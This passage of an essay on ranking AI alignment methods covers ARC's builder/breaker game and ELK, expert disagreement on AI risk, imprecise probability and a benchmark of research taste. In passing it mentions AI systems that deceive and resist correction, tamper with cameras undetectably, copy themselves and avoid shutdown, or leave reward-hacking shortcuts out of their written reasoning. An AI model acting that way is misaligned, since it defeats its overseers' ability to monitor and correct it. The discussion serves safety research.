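A rule that rejects any method with a plausible counterexample may reject every method, and then it can't rank them. *My research methodology* describes one story in which training on human feedback fails and another in which both amplification and debate fail. A developer choosing between RLHF and debate learns only that each fails in some possible story. The rule treats the two methods the same even if one's failure story has a probability of 1% and the other's has a probability of 40%.

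The main defence is that the rule is meant for research. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. They want methods that don't depend on how such systems turn out. They also argue that worst-case work is fast, since they can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

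If one case defeats every strategy anyone can think of, it may still show what extra fact about the world a successful method would need. Christiano counts this as a second way to succeed. In 2021, he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story.

Deployment is a different decision because if developers refuse to use any method, someone less careful may release a system instead. The ELK report expects a best-guess practical approach to use many of the strategies it has broken, and experimenters can use its counterexamples to decide which failures to look for. Surviving the game isn't enough to justify deployment either. Christiano expects the game to produce convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break them, but not a proof of safety. Developers would then still need to collect data, debug the code and measure costs,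 which he expects to take far more effort than the theory.

### Who decides what is plausible

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is compelling enough. Christiano replied in the comments on *My research methodology* that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". For instance, his story against the fourth proposal in the vault example involved an AI system that simulates the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a version in which the AI uses a less detailed, still unfamiliar model of the world raised the same difficulty, so he continued to reject the proposal.

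Because the bar is this low, the breaker is limited mainly by the conditions a counterexample must meet. For ELK, the breaker must describe a case where the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong, so borderline cases don't count.

People also disagree about what is normal. Christiano originally called a deceptive, uncorrectable AI system an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky objected that such a system is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody yet knows how to write code that avoids it. Christiano reworded the sentence but stood by its content. People who disagree this much about what is normal will probably also disagree about which counterexamples are far-fetched.

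The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A reader of Demski's post objected more sharply that the game leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted set of solutions. Suppose developers reward a system for approaching diamonds. Whether it learns to want diamonds or to want reward depends on details of training that they could study now, so a breaker who merely points out the second possibility may lead them to abandon a good method too early. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski answers that the builder can make this argument, and that the fault may lie with players who treat counterexamples as more conclusive than they are. This is a reasonable defence of the rules, but if most players make that mistake, the game will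 still lead them to reject too many proposals.

Whether a method survives also depends on the breaker's effort and skill. A method that nobody has attacked and one that experts attacked for a year without success both have no known counterexample. The least examined methods would therefore look best, as they do in a count of assumptions. Publishing who tried to break each method, and for how long, would help. Organisers could also plant a few flawed proposals, as developers can plant flawed models, to measure how much the breakers miss.

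### Ranking methods by their most plausible failure

Commenting on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher and forecaster, described five standards that an alignment scheme could meet:

- Naive: someone can tell a story about how it works.
- Typical case: after a hard search for problems, failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
- Worst case: the search finds no plausible failure.
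- Ordinary paranoia: the search finds no failure that is logically and physically possible.
- Security mindset: there is also a written argument for safety, with concrete and very probable premises.

Christiano saw little difference between the third and fourth standards because plausibility is a matter of degree. As a method improves, its most plausible remaining failure can become less and less plausible, until that failure is obviously not worth worrying about.

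This suggests ranking methods by how contrived a counterexample must be to defeat them, which would give an order even if every method fails somewhere. The ELK contest did this crudely, with a prize for strategies that needed an extra pessimistic assumption to break and an honorable mention for the best of the others. Some comparisons don't require judging probabilities. One strategy is better than another if it works in every world where the other works, and in some where the other fails. Removing the obvious hidden channels from the reporter's answers is probably an improvement of this kind.

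Most pairs of methods won't be so easy to compare, and somebody will have to decide which counterexample is more contrived. Counting the pessimistic assumptions in each would bring back the problem of granularity, because a breaker can describe the same transistor attack in one sentence or six. Each added detail also makes the story less probable without making the method safer. Judges should therefore assess the broadest description that still defeats the method, such as "the AI tampers with the camera in a way people can't detect", instead of one particular way of tampering.

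The most plausible failure can also be a poor guide to the total risk. Suppose one method has a single way to fail, with a 2% probability, and another has 50 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% probability. The second method looks safer by this measure, although it has about a 39% chance of failing in at least one way. Demski partly addresses this by asking whether a counterexample suggests many others like it, which together might be too probable to dismiss.

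### What the Center has done since

By 2025, the Alignment Research Center had moved on from trying to solve ELK directly. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor who found the ELK problem philosophically sensible, mentions that it is hard to turn into concrete experiments on current models. The Center's newer goal, described in *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), is easier to check. It is trying to use a model's internal structure to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic, at least as well as someone could by running the model on random inputs.

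Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe. Someone who understands this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. That estimate would be badly wrong if the conditions were not actually independent, and the same is true of estimates for stacked safety layers. The post reports the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress its author had seen at the Center since 2022, including methods that compete with sampling on some simple mathematical problems.

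The Center still reasons about worst cases. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside review of its agenda, lists the worst case as the target, and the main version of the new principle is supposed to hold for every possible setting of a network's parameters. The Center has also accepted a counterexample from cryptography and changed its strategy in response. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's parameters were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless. The plan is now to watch training and record each structure as it forms, according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account.

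In the same account, the researchers acknowledge that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that the plan depends primarily on two bets, that everything a computer program does has a good explanation and that finding such explanations for neural networks is practical. With only two assumptions, the plan would score very well on a bare count, but Christiano considers the first bet very likely to be right and gives the second less than even odds. He puts the chance of reaching the Center's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. He still thinks the work is worth doing, partly because he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing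 methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also sees a significant chance that, if the plan is going to fail, this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

The Alignment Research Center's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano wants to automate as much of their work as possible. The Center has also started a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimation algorithms for random networks. Unlike the judges in 2022, the organisers can measure an entry's accuracy. Breaking alignment proposals will probably be harder to automate, because no program can check whether a failure story is plausible. Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance. An AI system that looks for failures but has this fault could produce hundreds of convincing stories, and people would have to work out which were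 coherent.

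## Using weights when experts disagree

Christiano's odds on his two bets are one person's judgement, as is nearly every other probability in a weighted score. Informed people have given probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred on the largest questions about AI, so a ranking can depend on whose numbers it uses.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, whom the researchers found through the effective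 altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes were small, and persuasion did not account for all of them. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

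Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

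The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to exceed human cognitive performance at nearly all economically relevant tasks by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

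The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast anything. A list of an alignment method's assumptions, with a probability for each, is an argument of this kind, so some of the people a ranking is meant to inform may discount it whatever numbers it contains.

The researchers picked participants who disagreed, so the study shows how persistent such a gap can be, not how common it is. The institute has since set up a larger panel, which it surveys repeatedly. In the round from May and June 2026, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Their medians were:

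| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose two experts accept both figures for 2100 and treat these scenarios as the only possibilities. If one gives slow progress a 90% chance and the other gives rapid progress a 90% chance, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. The second estimate is about three times the first only because the experts disagree about how fast AI will progress. Asking them for conditional probabilities would show that they agree about the danger in each scenario.

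On a milder question, the probability of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert gave 62%. So superforecasters don't give low probabilities to every question about AI. But these medians don't show how much individual experts differ.

The exact question experts are asked also matters. One question in the institute's launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would later judge about AI progress. The report originally presented their answers as ordinary probabilities of that progress, and the institute revised it after a reader showed the error.

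### What a disputed number means

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s developed the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets and other choices that person would make. On this view, one person can meaningfully give an assumption a 70% probability while a colleague gives it 10%. The best argument for this view is that people have to choose anyway. A developer who spends a budget on debate instead of representation engineering is acting, other things being equal, as if debate were more likely to work. The developer makes that judgement with or without writing down a number, but it is harder to criticise without one.

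But Ramsey and Savage's rules require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other, so someone who says 0.12% and someone who says 20% can both satisfy them.

Daniel Ellsberg (1961) found a case where many reasonable people seem to have no single probability for an event. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer the bets whose odds they know, so they would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black has a probability below 1/3. For the same reason, most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black has a probability above 1/3.

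Theories of imprecise probability allow for this by representing a person's opinion as a set of probability assignments, which gives a range for each claim. For black, the range might run from 0 to 2/3. One option is clearly better than another only if it is better under every assignment in the set. This approach reflects the evidence more faithfully, but it can leave a person without guidance, and the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that it can permit clearly bad choices. Suppose your range for some claim is 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Each has a negative expected value somewhere in your range, so you may turn down both, although taking both would earn you $5 for certain. A defender can reply that you should judge the bets together if you know both are coming. That works for two bets, but a developer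 making safety decisions for years won't know which decisions are coming.

A third group thinks that numbers mislead when ignorance is the main problem. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They recommend testing each plan against many possible futures and choosing a plan that does acceptably in most of them. This avoids assigning a probability to each future, but someone still has to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out treats it as impossible.

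*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) makes the case for AI in particular, using the example of a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do, so in Dempster–Shafer theory the belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. A single probability of 1/3 is reasonable, but it depends on assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones.

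Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25% could hold 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The second set reflects almost total ignorance, but a policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which one the expert holds. Lohn suspects that this ambiguity explains some of the disagreement about AI risk, because people are answering different questions.

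The extra numbers are useful because they show where research would help most, but they aren't enough to determine what to do. A developer who is told that the ignorance is 0.996 must still decide whether to release the system.

Sometimes experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. One participant in the 2023 study thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Disagreement matters more when choosing between two alignment methods, because even a small difference in weights can change which method ranks higher.

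### Two methods with overlapping ranges

Suppose method X has three assumptions, and informed people put the probability of each between 0.80 and 0.95. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all three hold is between 0.80³ and 0.95³, or 0.51 and 0.86. Method Y has one assumption, whose probability they put between 0.50 and 0.90. The ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't show which method is better.

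Any rule for extracting a ranking has to bring in something else:

| Rule | X | Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the lowest values | 0.51 | 0.50 | X |
| Use the middle of each assumption's range | 0.67 | 0.70 | Y |
| Compare the highest values | 0.86 | 0.90 | Y |

The differences are so small that moving an endpoint slightly could reverse any of these results, and nobody can justify choosing an endpoint of 0.80 over 0.78. Without assuming independence, X's range is even wider, from 0.40 to 0.95.

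A break-even value is more useful than a forced ranking. If someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of X's three assumptions and treats them as independent, the probability that all three hold is about 0.73. X is then better than Y exactly when Y's assumption has a probability below 0.73. People who can't agree on that assumption's probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.73, or on an experiment to find out.

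Overlapping ranges can also hide complete agreement about how methods rank. Suppose a pessimist gives method X 0.55 and method Y 0.50, while an optimist gives X 0.85 and Y 0.80. The ranges overlap heavily, but both people rank X first. So anyone combining the numbers into ranges should first compare the methods separately for each person.

### Assumptions that cancel

This pattern arises naturally when people disagree mainly about an assumption that both methods need. Suppose methods V and W both require raters to recognise good work, and informed people give that assumption weights from 0.2 to 0.9. Each method also needs one further assumption. Assuming raters can recognise good work, people give V's further assumption a weight of 0.8 to 0.9 and W's a weight of 0.5 to 0.7.

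| Probability that raters are reliable | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16–0.18 | 0.10–0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.72–0.81 | 0.45–0.63 |

Across all these people, V ranges from 0.16 to 0.81 and W from 0.10 to 0.63, which looks hopeless. But V is ahead in both rows, and it would be ahead for any probability in between. If S is the shared assumption, A is V's further assumption and B is W's, the comparison is

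P(S) × P(A | S) against P(S) × P(B | S)

and P(S) cancels as long as it isn't zero. In bits, S adds the same weight to both scores. A pessimist and an optimist about raters can therefore agree on the order without settling their main dispute.

If two methods share an assumption, their other probabilities have to be conditional on it. Suppose V and W both need reliable raters, and there is a 0.5 chance that the raters are reliable. V also needs a stable internal representation of honesty, which has a 0.6 chance of existing whether or not the raters are reliable. W also needs a faithful reward model, which has a chance of 0.7 if the raters are reliable and 0.3 if they aren't, or 0.5 overall. Someone who leaves out the shared assumption and compares 0.6 with 0.5 will choose V. The right comparison is 0.6 with 0.7, which favors W. Its overall chance of having everything it needs is 0.35, against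 0.30 for V.

Cancelling also fails if one method has a backup. Suppose V's further assumption has a weight of 0.85 and W's has 0.6, but W has a second safeguard that works 30% of the time when the raters are unreliable. If the assumption that the raters are reliable has a weight of 0.9, V scores 0.77 and W scores 0.57. If it has a weight of 0.2, V scores 0.17 and W scores 0.36, so the order again depends on the disputed number.

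In Dung and Mai's table, six of the seven methods are prone to dangerous generalization, so people who disagree about how AI systems generalize could ignore that column when comparing any two of the six. They would first have to check that the crosses for both methods stand for the same assumption, which was not true of the crosses for capability growth. They couldn't ignore the column when comparing one of the six with Scientist AI. The better method may still be unfit for release. If the assumption about the raters has a 0.2 probability of holding, the chance that all of V's assumptions hold is less than one in five.

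### How often researchers agree on a comparison

Cancelling helps only if people agree about what remains. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gives some evidence of how well safety researchers agree when they compare two things directly, though they compared research proposals rather than alignment methods. The paper introduces a benchmark to test whether AI models can judge such proposals as experienced researchers do.

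Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four researchers to a question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues tested each preference against the two researchers who were not in that discussion.

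Before discussion, the outside researchers agreed with a preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept these preferences only if the two scores also differed by at least two points, and they limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%.

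So the 77% describes pairs chosen because somebody saw a clear difference. For an ordinary pair, a developer should expect something closer to 53%. That figure may be too pessimistic for ranking alignment methods, because one model wrote all the proposals, many may have been about equally good, and the researchers had only about ten minutes for each, including discussion.

In the recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty, and 17% came from a misreading by one researcher. More careful reading can prevent the misreadings, but better probability estimates won't resolve disagreements about how to weigh the three criteria.

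The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tries out of 20, so this result is barely distinguishable from luck. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested did clearly better than chance.

A low score may come from one repeated error. The researchers and the models were both told not to reward a proposal for how closely it answered its question, but the models tended to do so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It averaged 60% overall, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

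The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the researchers formed their preferences through discussion while the models worked alone. In the comments on the forum version of *TASTE*, one of the researchers behind it accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

*TASTE* measures agreement with a small group of researchers. It does not measure whether a proposal would succeed, since nobody carried out the proposals, and it does not involve estimating the probability of any assumption. A model that scored 100% would have learned the group's taste, including its mistakes. The model could save the group time, but its output would not be independent evidence about which methods are safe.

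### Combining and scoring experts

The simplest way to combine many people's answers into one number is to average them, but there are several kinds of average. The ordinary average of the 2023 groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. The choice of formula changes the result sixfold without adding any information about AI.

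When experts disagree, an analyst should multiply each expert's probabilities together before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert gives two independent assumptions probabilities of 0.9 each and another gives them 0.3 each. Averaging first gives 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Multiplying first gives 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45. The second figure is right for an analyst who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be correct, because learning that the first assumption is true would be a reason to trust the more optimistic expert about the second. The assumptions are therefore not independent for the analyst, even though each expert considers them independent.

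Equal weights are hard to justify if some experts are much better judges than others. Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts answer these along with the questions of interest. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about 90% of the time. Those who do badly enough get no weight.

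The method needs perhaps ten or more test questions that draw on the same knowledge as the real ones, and few such questions exist for alignment assumptions. The assumptions that matter most concern systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can check them before the decision is made. Questions about the next few years can be checked sooner, but they may not show which experts are more reliable. In a 2022 tournament that preceded the exchange between sceptics and concerned participants, AI specialists and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments but disagreed about extinction. Scoring them on the near-term questions would have given both groups similar weights and provided little evidence about whose long-run estimate to trust.

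Large disagreements are easy to settle when events repeat, but the arrival of very capable AI will not happen many times. If one forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a probability of 20%, another gives each 0.12%, and none happens, the result favours the second by about 85 to 1.

Asking more people also won't make up for this if they learn their opinions from each other. For both groups in the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it means that ten estimates from one circle contain much less information than ten independent estimates.

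Laboratories could create better test questions from their own unpublished results. Before Google released its figures on the accidental penalty for written reasoning, it could have described the training run to outside experts and asked them to predict what share of shortcuts the model would leave unmentioned by the end. Developers who plant flaws in models could ask experts to predict how many the testers will find. A few dozen such questions, sorted by subject, would show who understands current systems. If they covered both older results and newer ones from more capable models, they would also show whether people who predict well for one generation of systems still do so for the next.
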